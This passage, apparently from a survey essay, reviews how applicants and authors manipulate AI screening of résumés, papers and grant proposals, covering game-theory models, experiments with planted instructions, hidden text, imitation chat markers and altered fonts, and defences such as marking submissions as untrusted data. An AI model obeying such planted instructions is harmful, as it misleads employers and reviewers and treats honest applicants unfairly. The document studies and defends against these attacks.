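where η is the score the person would get without gaming, γ is the person's gaming ability, β is the weight that the employer's decision puts on the score, and m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The employer wants to know η but sees only x. More weight on the score means more gaming, which makes the score less informative.

Suppose that m is 1, and that honest scores and gaming ability are unrelated and vary by the same amount. An employer that ignores gaming sets the weight at 1, which would be right if nobody gamed. Once people game the score, the employer's decisions are no more accurate than if it had ignored the score and treated everyone as average. If the employer keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, the weight settles at about 0.68, and the average squared error falls to 32% of its original level. The best weight is lower, about 0.59, which reduces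 the error to 29% of that level.

Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes discipline, because people game less at that weight, so the scores become more reliable and the employer's own data would justify a weight of 0.74. If the employer then raises the weight, the gaming returns. Competition makes restraint even harder. Applicants write for employers in general, so an employer who gives their documents too little weight loses information without changing how anyone writes.

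The model assumes that gaming ability is of no use to the employer, which is reasonable for a warehouse job but less so for a marketing job. Chatbots could change the result in two ways. They make text easier to manipulate, which raises m. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) showed that when manipulation is easier or the stakes are higher, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what the employer wants to know. But if everyone has a similar chatbot, people may differ less in gaming ability, and if they didn't differ at all, the scores would be as informative as before. The differences between writing models suggest that this hasn't fully happened.

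### Secret and random rules

Most of these models assume that applicants know the rule. Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping it secret a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Milli and colleagues describe how self-published romance authors traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues also suggest that an institution could start with a lenient cut-off and raise it gradually as people learn.

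Secrecy also does little to protect a simple filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek rejected Dalvi and colleagues' assumption that attackers know the filter perfectly, but they also developed efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it. A language model is far more complicated, yet applicants can practise on a public chatbot without the employer noticing. How much they learn depends on how similar the chatbot is to the employer's model. Sandström and Thelwall's models agreed only loosely about grant proposals, so practising on the wrong model would be a poor guide.

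Another option is to make the decision partly random. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue that this can improve accuracy and save people the cost of gaming. In the worked example, with c at 10 and a firm cut-off at 0.6, crossing the line is worth 1, so people game their scores to cross it. If the chance of passing instead rises steadily from 0% at a score of 0.5 to 100% at 0.7, adding 0.05 to a score improves the chance by 25 percentage points. That is worth 0.25 but costs 0.5, so nobody games. The employer still makes mistakes about people near 0.6, but it misjudges 5% of all applicants, compared with 10% under the firm cut-off.

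Randomness can help even when no firm cut-off works. At a cost of 1, every applicant would find a perfect score worthwhile if it guaranteed passing. If the chance of passing is instead nine-tenths of the score, applicants lose more than they gain by inflating their scores, and qualified applicants pass 72% of the time, compared with 27% for the rest. However, many qualified applicants would be rejected by chance, which they might find hard to accept.

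A language model's scores already vary from run to run, so chance partly decides which submissions near the cut-off pass, even if nobody intended it. Averaging ten runs, as Thelwall and colleagues did with British grant applications, makes the ranking more stable but removes most of this randomness. Random rules also work only if people can't keep trying, because a spammer could otherwise send the same message until it got through.

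Audits reduce the value of gaming more directly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds the risk of an audit to the theory. In the worked example, if audits caught a fifth of those who inflated their scores, passing that way would be worth 0.8 instead of 1, and people would add at most 0.08 to their scores instead of 0.1. An auditor can prove that a job title is false or that a file contains hidden text, but would find it much harder to prove that someone made an ordinary job sound impressive.

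### Many employers, one model

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's screening model can usually try elsewhere, but this helps less if other employers use the same model. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. All five would reject only one qualified person in 100,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten if they used the same model and it always reached the same decision about each person. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that dependence on the same vendors could systematically shut some applicants out of work, and notes that little research exists on how hiring algorithms affect applicants.

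Sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that firms that share an algorithm may hire weaker people than firms that each use their own method, even if each of those methods is less accurate. After the first firm hires from a shared ranking, the second chooses from the remaining applicants on the same list, with the same mistakes in it, whereas its own recruiters would have judged them independently. Firms that share a ranking may also all interview the same few people, most of whom can accept only one job.

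Some models give less pessimistic results. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest loss that shared advice can cause in one kind of hiring market and concludes that such advice seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Exclusion could still be a problem, because overall welfare can stay high while a small group does very badly. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models choose the carriers. The language models agreed with one another to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to the choices.

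This analysis assumes that employers who share a model make the same decisions. Two employers who use the same language model with different prompts and job descriptions will sometimes disagree, so the real risk is between the two extremes of the five-employer example.

Sharing a model also lowers the cost of gaming. Suppose again that c is 10. If five employers use different models, an applicant has to tailor the résumé to each one, at the full cost each time. If they use the same model, one version works for all five, and the cost per application falls to 2. This is below 2.5, the point at which no cut-off can separate the candidates. But a vendor that serves many employers can also reduce gaming by putting less weight on polished text, which gives applicants less reason to polish. An employer that did this alone would mostly lose information.

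## Experiments with hidden text and planted instructions

An applicant can plant an instruction in a document with almost no effort, and the cut-off models predict that an employer can't correct for gaming this easy. But the cut-off models don't predict how far one planted sentence will move a language model's score. Researchers have measured this by giving language models the same résumés and research papers with and without added text.

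### One added sentence

Baxi and colleagues asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They then added a sentence to one résumé and had the models rank all ten again. The sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to put the candidate above everyone else, and neither version mentioned any new qualification.

The researchers repeated each test 100 times and shuffled the résumés each time. Shuffling matters because order alone can change the result. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second.

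In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, five candidates had five years and five had ten. The table shows how many places the résumé with the added sentence gained on average and, in brackets, how often it rose.

| Candidate with the added sentence | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
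| Same experience as all the others | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Ten years, in the mixed pool | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Five years, in the mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

In a pool of ten equally strong résumés, each starts at 5.5th place on average, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. With DeepSeek, the gain was close to that whether the planted sentence was praise or an order. With GPT-4o-mini, praise mostly had no effect, but the order often worked. One of the GPT-4o-mini figures for praise is probably wrong, because résumés reportedly rose in only 7.4% of rounds but gained 0.64 places on average, which would require a climb of more than eight places each time.

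The most worrying result is DeepSeek's response to an order from a weaker candidate. If the model normally ranked the five more experienced candidates first, the other five would start in eighth place on average. A gain of 6.5 places would move such a candidate to between first and second, ahead of people with twice the experience. The paper's abstract says weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates this result. Stronger candidates gained less because they would start in third place on average and so had less room to rise.

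The experiment covered one job and just ten candidates, and it measured quality only by years of experience. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and many models have come out since. The researchers pasted the résumés into the prompt as plain text, so the results don't show whether a sentence hidden in a PDF would have reached the model.

### When most applicants do it

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once. With DeepSeek, the gains shrank as more résumés carried it, and the share of them that moved up approached zero once about 80% of the pool had the sentence. The effect of orders on GPT-4o-mini weakened similarly. In the mixed pool, weaker candidates gained more than stronger ones when few used the trick, but their advantage also faded as more of their group used it.

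Part of this saturation is simple arithmetic. Suppose the model puts every résumé with the sentence above every résumé without it. If k of the ten résumés have the sentence, they take the first k places, and their average gain is

5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

That is 4.5 places for a single résumé, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and 0 for all ten.

However, competition alone doesn't explain why so few résumés rose when 80% of them contained the sentence. If the model had still ranked all eight résumés with the sentence above the two without it, and otherwise kept the same order, about two thirds of the eight would have risen. The measured share was close to zero, which suggests that DeepSeek gave the sentence less weight when it appeared in most of the résumés.

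A model that scores one résumé at a time can't compare applicants with one another. It might give a top score to everyone who planted an instruction. Those applicants would gain no advantage over each other, but they would all rank above the honest ones. Thelwall and colleagues had their models score grant applications separately, and an employer could easily do the same with résumés. Baxi and colleagues did not test separate scoring, so their results are weak evidence that widespread use would make planted instructions harmless.

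### Planted orders in research papers

Experiments on peer review use real documents and much larger samples. Some reviewers upload papers to a chatbot and ask it for a review, even when the conference forbids it, so authors have a reason to hide text in their PDFs. In 2025, people found such text in several preprints.

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) hid one of these orders in two papers that a leading AI conference had rejected, then uploaded each paper to ChatGPT five times. GPT-4o gave one paper an average score of 8.3 out of 10 without the order and 8.7 with it, and gave the other 8.0 in both cases. The reviews still listed weaknesses when the order was present. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the file contained a hidden instruction, it correctly answered that it did, so the text had reached the model. In a larger test, five orders from real preprints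 had no measurable effect.

The researchers then wrote two instructions of their own, which read like additions to the reviewer's request rather than orders to disregard it. Both imitated the markers that chat software uses to show where a user's message begins. To make the test realistic, the researchers collected four review requests from academics and used each one ten times per paper with GPT-4o.

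| Model | Rejected papers tested | Average score without planted text | With the first text | With the second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.2 |

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, was no harder to manipulate than GPT-4o. In a related test on GPT-4o, the planted text was an instruction to use unusual characters in the review, which would let an author prove that the reviewer had used a chatbot. For two papers, the instruction worked at least 90% of the time with the imitation markers and at most 5% of the time without them. Removing such markers from uploaded files is therefore an easy precaution, although Collu and colleagues sometimes succeeded with disguised markers.

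Text that works on one company's model may fail on another's. A different planted text, meant to stop the model from reviewing the paper, succeeded every time with GPT-4o and o3 but only 35% of the time with Gemini. Collu and colleagues suspected they had not found the right markers for Gemini.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that models often give high scores before anyone tries to manipulate them. GPT-4o rated rejected papers at about 8, so an instruction to be positive could not raise the scores much. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. Without any planted text, it gave 479 of 500 rejected papers a score of 5 or more, the range in which human reviewers had put at least 95% of accepted papers.

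The wording of the planted text also matters. A general instruction to be positive raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 6.86 to 7.21. An instruction to give a perfect 10 worked 30% of the time, and the model never gave a 10 without it. The same instruction worked nearly 57% of the time on the older GPT-4o-mini. But the reviewer's own prompt could have a larger effect than the general instruction to be positive. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as an extremely critical reviewer, the share of papers that scored 8 fell from 50% to 7%, and the average score fell by about a point.

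The largest comparison is *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, in which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers. They altered a font so that a person saw harmless words on the page while software extracted an instruction to be positive. They looked at the papers that had scored below 8 without the instruction. The table shows the results for papers submitted to one conference in 2025. The last column combines their figures into the share of all papers that the instruction raised from below 8 to 8 or more.

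| Model | Papers below 8 without the order | Share of those whose score rose | Share of all papers lifted to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 60% | 26% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 14% | 75% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 81% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 96% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 14% | 76% | 9% |

The Gemini models had already given 86% of papers an 8 or more, so the planted instruction made a difference to relatively few. If only the low-scoring papers count, these models look about ten times as easy to manipulate as GPT-5.4. Some scores may have risen by chance, because a model can score the same paper differently on a second reading. This matters most for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores rarely rose.

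Even for a single model, the results vary with the documents. The same instruction to GPT-4o-mini raised the scores of 96% of low-scoring papers from a 2022 conference, compared with 26% in the table. An employer therefore can't assume that a published success rate applies to its own applicants.

The studies also handled files differently. Collu and colleagues uploaded PDFs by hand to chat websites, which extract the text in their own way and may add instructions that users can't see. Li and colleagues used the companies' developer interfaces, and Baxi and colleagues didn't use files. A different way of reading files isn't necessarily safer. Collu and colleagues' planted text still worked in most trials on ChatPDF, a service with its own software for reading PDFs.

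Newer models are not always harder to manipulate. OpenAI's models became much more resistant between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, but Google's small models barely changed in the year before May 2026. Many of the models in these tests are small and cheap, and an employer with thousands of résumés might well choose one. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate system, in which several AI agents review a paper in stages, and reports that automated review remains vulnerable to manipulation.

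### Separating instructions from submissions

The simplest defence is to tell the model to treat a submission as material to judge and not to follow any instructions inside it. Roy and colleagues tested this on four models that anyone can download. They planted three kinds of text in résumés: orders to shortlist the candidate, false notes that someone in authority had approved an exception, and suggestions to accept related experience in place of a requirement. Without protection, three of the four models often complied.

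The researchers then added a warning to the employer's instructions. In some tests they also marked the start and end of the résumé, or replaced its spaces with a special character so that the model could recognize the applicant's text throughout.

Roy and colleagues say that such measures can reduce compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but not for every model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone stopped every attempt. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied much less often when the researchers combined the warning with the special character. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even with both. An employer would have to test the defence on its own model and retest it after changing the model or the prompt.

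An employer's own staff can also give the model instructions. The models complied 65% of the time when a user without permission told them to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate. Stating who could make exceptions reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text reduced it further. A model that refused every such request would be safer but would also block exceptions that a manager had the right to make.

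In the cases that Roy and colleagues compared, attempts by applicants or staff to manipulate the model reversed its decision 93 times, and in all 93 cases the model's explanation contained a new error or contradiction. New errors or contradictions appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases in which the decision stayed the same. For example, a model might write that a candidate met a requirement when the résumé gave no evidence of it. An employer could look for such errors by checking the explanations for shortlisted candidates against their résumés.

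### ResumeShield

Barach (2026) combines a marked block with several filters in *ResumeShield*, a free program for employers that use another company's model and can't retrain it. The program prepares a résumé in four steps:

1. It keeps only the text that a web browser would display.
2. It deletes invisible characters and replaces letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.
3. It removes phrases that seem to address the screening software.
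4. It puts the remaining text in a marked block, which the employer's instructions describe as untrusted data.

The program also deletes any copies of the block's markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't end the block early and write instructions after it.

Barach tested the program on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained planted instructions. Half of the instructions used familiar wording, and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filters.

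| Protection | Share of planted orders that worked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Removing suspicious phrases | 61% |
| Removing text that a browser would not display | 33% |
| All three filters, without the marked block | 17% |
| Marked block alone | 0% |
| Everything | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence about real language models because Barach used a simple program in place of one. The program was written to follow instructions outside the block and ignore those inside it, so the block was certain to work. Barach acknowledges this and expects some instructions to succeed with a real model, as they did with Nemotron-3-Ultra in Roy and colleagues' experiment. The filter results are more useful because they show that paraphrased instructions can get through all three filters.

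ResumeShield also flags suspicious résumés for a person to check. It flagged 68 of the 72 résumés with planted instructions and none of the 32 clean ones. But a sample of 32 is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, or about 90 of every 1,000 honest applicants. The current version also can't read PDFs or Word files, which offer more places to hide text.

All four résumés that the detector missed had paraphrased instructions in visible text. Barach calls this a dilemma for applicants, because software can detect that an instruction is hidden, but a person can notice one that is visible. Applicants run the risk of being noticed even if recruiters open few résumés, since an instruction that works moves the résumé into the group they open.

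### Orders and false facts

Telling a model to treat a résumé as data doesn't prevent data injection, in which an applicant hides a false claim, such as ten years' experience. The claim can mislead the model without containing any instruction for it to follow. According to Barach, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many hiring systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it.

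The defences differ in what they can stop:

| Defence | Planted order | Hidden false fact | Visible false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the résumé as data | Often, depending on the model | No | No |
| Scoring only fixed fields | Mostly | No | No |
| Reading the page as displayed | Only if it is hidden | Yes | No |
| Checking facts with an outside source | No | Yes | Yes |

An employer could have one model fill in a form from the résumé and a second model score the form without seeing the résumé. If the form accepts only a number for years of experience and a yes or no for a nursing licence, an instruction in the résumé to rank the applicant first cannot reach the second model. But the instruction might still cause the first model to enter ten years instead of five, and if the résumé falsely claims ten years, the second model would receive that number.

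The form also discards much of what makes a language model useful, such as its ability to recognize relevant experience the employer didn't think to ask about. A box for a written summary would restore some of that, but it would also let a planted instruction reach the second model. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Barach tested this arrangement.

Reading the page as displayed protects against both hidden facts and hidden instructions. Optical character recognition, for example, would read the harmless words that Li and colleagues' altered font displayed, not the instruction behind them. But it misreads some text and loses figures and formatting. An employer could instead compare the text extracted from the file with the text visible on the page, much as search engines compared two copies of a page to detect cloaking. A large difference would be a reason for a person to check the file, but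 not proof of cheating, since ordinary software can also leave invisible text in a document.

None of this helps against a false claim in the visible text, such as the clerk's four invented analysts, which only a reference check or a test would expose.

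## Experiments with rewriting that adds no new facts

Applicants can also raise a model's score without inserting instructions or inventing facts. In presentation-only rewriting, they reword and reframe the visible text but leave the underlying facts and evidence unchanged. The clerk who turned "Prepared monthly sales reports" into data analysis and stakeholder management did this by hand, and a chatbot can do it to a whole résumé in seconds. Defences against hidden text can't catch it because people and software read the same words, and a reference check would confirm every fact.

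### Repackaging research papers

The most detailed test used research papers. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tried to raise the scores that AI reviewers gave to more than 500 unpublished papers on AI, all with middling scores to begin with. Their rewriting system had more freedom in some parts of a paper than in others:

| Part of the paper | What the system could do |
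|---|---|
| Abstract, introduction, related work, discussion, conclusion | Rewrite freely, but make no claim that the original didn't support |
| Descriptions of methods and analysis of results | Rephrase and reorganize, but keep the facts |
| Data, tables, figures, equations, proofs, numerical results | Nothing |

The system then worked in a loop, for up to eight rounds:

1. The AI reviewer writes three reviews of the paper, following a leading conference's official guidelines.
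2. The rewriting system picks out the strengths and criticisms that recur in the reviews.
3. It chooses from more than 20 strategies, such as adding a list of the paper's contributions, and avoids any that have already backfired.
4. It edits the paper, and the AI reviewer writes three new reviews.
5. A judging model compares the new reviews with the original ones. The system keeps the new version only if its reviews are clearly more favourable and it beats the best version so far.

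| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Yang and colleagues counted a gain of at least one point as a success. Across the three reviewer models, the average success rate was 75.1% and the average gain was 1.21 points out of 10. The same models scored 64 older papers whose acceptance decisions were known, and rated the accepted ones only 0.94 to 1.17 points above the rejected ones. Rewriting therefore raised scores by about as much as the usual gap between accepted and rejected papers.

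Luck explains little of the gains. Repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.28 points or less, so picking the highest-scoring of eight versions would add only about 0.2 by chance. But scores for papers that lacked important experiments levelled off at about 5 to 5.5, and the conference's acceptance threshold lies between 5 and 6.

### Strengths and criticisms

Stressing a paper's strengths worked more reliably than answering criticisms. The reviews became more positive about strengths in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. Even among the rounds that raised the score, criticism became harsher in 15.8%.

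A likely reason is that a reviewer can repeat praise already in the paper, such as a claim that the work is the first of its kind. Criticisms are often about something missing, such as a test on more data, which rewording cannot supply. Mentioning the gap to explain it may also draw attention to it.

Rounds in which the system rewrote the comparison with earlier research produced a new best version 49.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for all rounds and 27.8% for rounds that included local polishing. A round could combine several strategies, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

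One paper's score rose from 3 to 6 after rewriting. The paper proposed a new measure for a data analysis technique and tested it on two datasets, which the first review considered too few for a leading conference. The rewritten version described the datasets as "complementary data regimes". The new review repeated this phrase as a strength, though it still complained mildly that there were only two. Three of the six original criticisms disappeared, and the two new ones came from minor limitations that the rewritten version acknowledged.

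Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers mistake the appearance of dealing with a problem for a solution. That fits the two datasets but not every change. One original criticism was that the paper lacked an analysis of how much computing its method needed. The rewritten paper included one, which was a good reason to drop the criticism.

### Would human reviewers reward the same changes?

The rewriting probably changed more than the presentation. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, and judged the scientific content to be the same in only 20. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), the experimental set-up scored 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. Part of the gain may therefore have come from rewritten papers that claimed more than the originals on the same evidence.

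One objection is that the rewritten papers were better written, so human reviewers would have raised their scores too. Yang and colleagues reply that better writing can't explain why the same two datasets were first criticized and then praised. This is a good argument about one paper, but no human reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether people are harder to impress than language models.

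Human readers do respond to presentation to some extent. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites research by Wiles and colleagues in which software that helped people write their résumés improved the writing and increased hiring, so the objection is probably partly right. But the rewriting system could get 24 trial reviews from the AI reviewer in eight rounds, and an author can't ask the human who will judge the paper for that many beforehand.

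### Models that favour machine-written résumés

Xu and colleagues tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common and had seven models write their own versions. The models then evaluated the résumés. After controlling for content quality, Xu and colleagues found a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of a model's own version over the human one, and it was highest for GPT-4o. These percentages measure how far the choices departed from even treatment, not how often the machine-written version won.

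In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. If 10 of every 100 people with human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 12 to 16 of every 100 who used the employer's model would. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

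When models chose between two machine-written versions, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over LLaMA 3.3's by 69% and over GPT-4o's by 28%. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own text. This suggests that those two favour machine-written text in general, and that an applicant can get much of the advantage from any good chatbot. The advantage should shrink as more applicants use chatbots, which would leave people who write their own résumés at the bottom of the ranking.

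One explanation is that models recognize their own style. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Xu and colleagues therefore tried telling the evaluating model to ignore where a résumé came from, and having it vote alongside smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own text. These measures reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

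### Faults that a model doesn't notice

Researchers can also test what a model rewards by making documents worse and checking whether it criticizes the changes. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, did this with six real proposals to a British research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. They introduced 42 kinds of fault, one at a time, and had GPT-OSS-20B review the altered proposals. Other models then checked whether each review criticized the fault or an obvious consequence of it.

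The reviews detected 21.2% of the faults overall. They did best on misalignment between the proposal and the funding call, with an average detection score of 0.41 out of 1, and worst on unclear writing, with 0.06. They found roughly a third of the faults in budgets and a tenth of those in the team's expertise. When the researchers removed the explanations of acronyms, the reviews never mentioned the omission, although human reviewers whom Thorne and colleagues consulted beforehand had specifically mentioned unexplained acronyms as a problem.

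The misalignment figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers created those faults by altering the funding call, not the proposal. The model's training data probably included similar calls, so the changes may have stood out. All six proposals also came from one university, and one model wrote all the reviews.

The result for unclear writing is consistent with Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which polishing helped modestly. A model can often work out an unexplained term from context, so the writer isn't penalized for leaving out the explanation. An applicant who writes only for such a model has less reason to explain things, which would make the shortlisted proposals harder for human experts to read.

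### Competition for a place in AI answers

These experiments altered one document at a time, but research papers and grant proposals compete. Generative engine optimization, the practice of editing pages to appear in AI answers, provides the closest available test of what happens when competitors also rewrite, because several pages compete for space in each answer.

In 2024 Aggarwal and colleagues reported that rewriting a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, traces the figure to an experiment in which GPT-3.5 received five pages from Google's results and wrote an answer from them. Adding quotations to one of the pages raised its share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, on a measure that gave more weight to text near the beginning. The page was already among the five, so the experiment couldn't show that rewriting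 helps a page get found, and it didn't measure visits.

The effect also seems smaller with newer models. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, used a similar measure and found that adding quotations raised a page's share by about 10% with GPT-OSS-120B and 12% with Llama 3.3. Keyword stuffing, which had lowered visibility in the 2024 experiment, raised the share by 2% and 7% respectively. These gains are small, but they are a reason not to assume that language models ignore keyword stuffing.

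*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting methods on more than 16,000 documents in six areas, including news, books and video games. It measured whether rewriting a page made the model cite it earlier. According to Martinez, only three of the 54 combinations of method and area produced a significant improvement. The page's rank in the list of documents that the model received mattered much more. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2024 result, because a page can take up more of an answer without the model citing it earlier.

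Rewriting can even backfire when a search has to retrieve the page first. Martinez describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues that included this search stage. Rewriting the main text made pages about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 search results and reduced final citations by 6%. Job applicants could have the same problem if an employer uses keyword software to choose which résumés a language model sees. A fluent rewrite that replaces "Excel" with "data tools" might score better with the model, but the keyword software could filter it out first.

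Evidence from live websites is scarce. Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found none showing that a technique helps pages get found or attract visitors over the long term and across several platforms. On one website, referrals from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owner optimized some of the pages, but referrals to the other pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew.

### The same text under two tests

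Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure success. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) took product descriptions altered by a method called StealthRank and ranked them with the same model under two procedures. The descriptions gained an average equivalent to 2.3 places in a list of ten under StealthRank's own evaluation program, but less than half a place under GEO-BENCH's shared procedure.

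The two procedures differed in how they formatted the prompt, worded the request and listed the products. The shared one also shuffled the products ten times and took the middle result. Nimase and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so the cause of the drop is unclear. StealthRank adds odd strings of text to a description rather than rewriting it, but small changes in the set-up could also distort the measured value of rewriting. A vendor that advertises résumés optimized for AI screening could therefore report a large gain that disappears under an employer's prompt.

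### When competitors rewrite too

The gains shrink as more competitors adopt the same methods. Puerto and colleagues observed this when several pages used a method at once, and Sourirajan and colleagues measured it in groups of five pages. The pages' shares of an answer add up to 100%, so if all five start at 20% and improve equally, each still has 20%.

In Sourirajan and colleagues' experiment, an unedited page had a share of 20.0% when none of its four competitors had been rewritten. Its share averaged 18.0% across tests in which anywhere from none to all four had been. When all four had been rewritten, a page that used any single technique got a smaller share than it would have had if no page had been rewritten. But with GPT-OSS-120B, every technique still did better on average than leaving the page alone. Rewriting helped each page, but most of the benefit was lost when the others were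 rewritten too.

Sourirajan and colleagues then trained a model to look at the competing pages and choose a combination of techniques. This model held up best against competition, but a rating of how faithfully the resulting answers reflected the original source fell from 8.29 to 4.90. Some of the new material may have been accurate, since the instructions had forbidden invented quotations and numbers and the rating also penalizes true additions. Even so, competition seems to lead writers to go beyond rewording and add claims.

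*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated many rounds of ranking and rewriting. In each round, a model ranked the pages, and a statistical program found the five measurable features, such as length or the number of headings, that best distinguished the winners. Another model, instructed to preserve the facts, then rewrote about 29% of the losing pages to resemble the winners. A third model judged the quality of the pages.

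After 20 rounds, the correlation between a page's resemblance to the winners and its quality had fallen slightly in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average. It fell much less, or not at all, when Gao and colleagues had the pages rewritten towards randomly chosen features. The quality of the pages didn't generally fall. An employer in the same position might see no decline in the applications and still choose less well among them, though the effect was small and the simulation kept the same ranking model throughout.

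### Rehearsal

Rehearsal means testing drafts on the gatekeeper's model, or a similar one, before submitting. The clerk could paste the job advertisement and the résumé into a chatbot, ask for a score from 1 to 10, revise the résumé and ask again. Spammers had a similar advantage when they could send test messages through a filter.

Feedback makes rewriting much more effective. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a single rewrite after one round of reviews raised Claude Sonnet 4's scores by 0.33 points on average. Eight rounds with a fixed set of strategies raised them by 0.90, and the full system, which chose its strategies in response to the reviews, raised them by 1.53. Nimase and colleagues found a similar difference with product descriptions. When a model wrote sales pitches without feedback, products moved up about half a place in a list of ten. They moved up 1.6 places when the same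 model could test versions on the ranking model, using an average of 74 trial rankings per product.

Rehearsal isn't essential, however. In the same tests, a general rewrite by GPT-4o-mini, which had no access to the ranking model, gained 1.1 places. After correction for the many comparisons, the difference between this gain and the rehearsed version's was not statistically significant.

Most applicants don't know which model an employer uses, so it matters whether gains transfer from one model to another. Yang and colleagues had each reviewer score papers that the system had rewritten for the others:

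| Model used for rehearsal | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 points when the same model did both jobs and 0.88 when different models did them, so about 60% of the benefit carried over. The benefit carried over best between the two Claude models and hardly at all from GPT-5-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All nine figures are multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be if the test had used five papers with three reviews each. If the sample was that small, some of the differences may be due to chance.

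Nimase and colleagues tested on a larger scale, with 729 products and pages, whether methods that work well on one language model also work well on others. They generally did, but the size of the gain varied a lot. The general rewrite gained 2.5 places in the ranking with Mistral-7B and 0.7 with GPT-4o-mini. An applicant who tests a rewrite on a different model from the one screening applications can therefore expect some benefit but can't tell how much.

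The more technical methods also depend on the ranking prompt, not just the model. Three methods in the same study used the ranking model's internals to find strings of text that would raise a product's rank. They did worse than ordinary rewriting when the ranking prompt differed from the one used to find the strings. Persuasive prose depends less on the exact prompt, so it is better suited to job applicants, who rarely see an employer's instructions. Grant applicants can often learn more about how they will be judged, since funders tend to publish their criteria.

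### Detecting rewritten text

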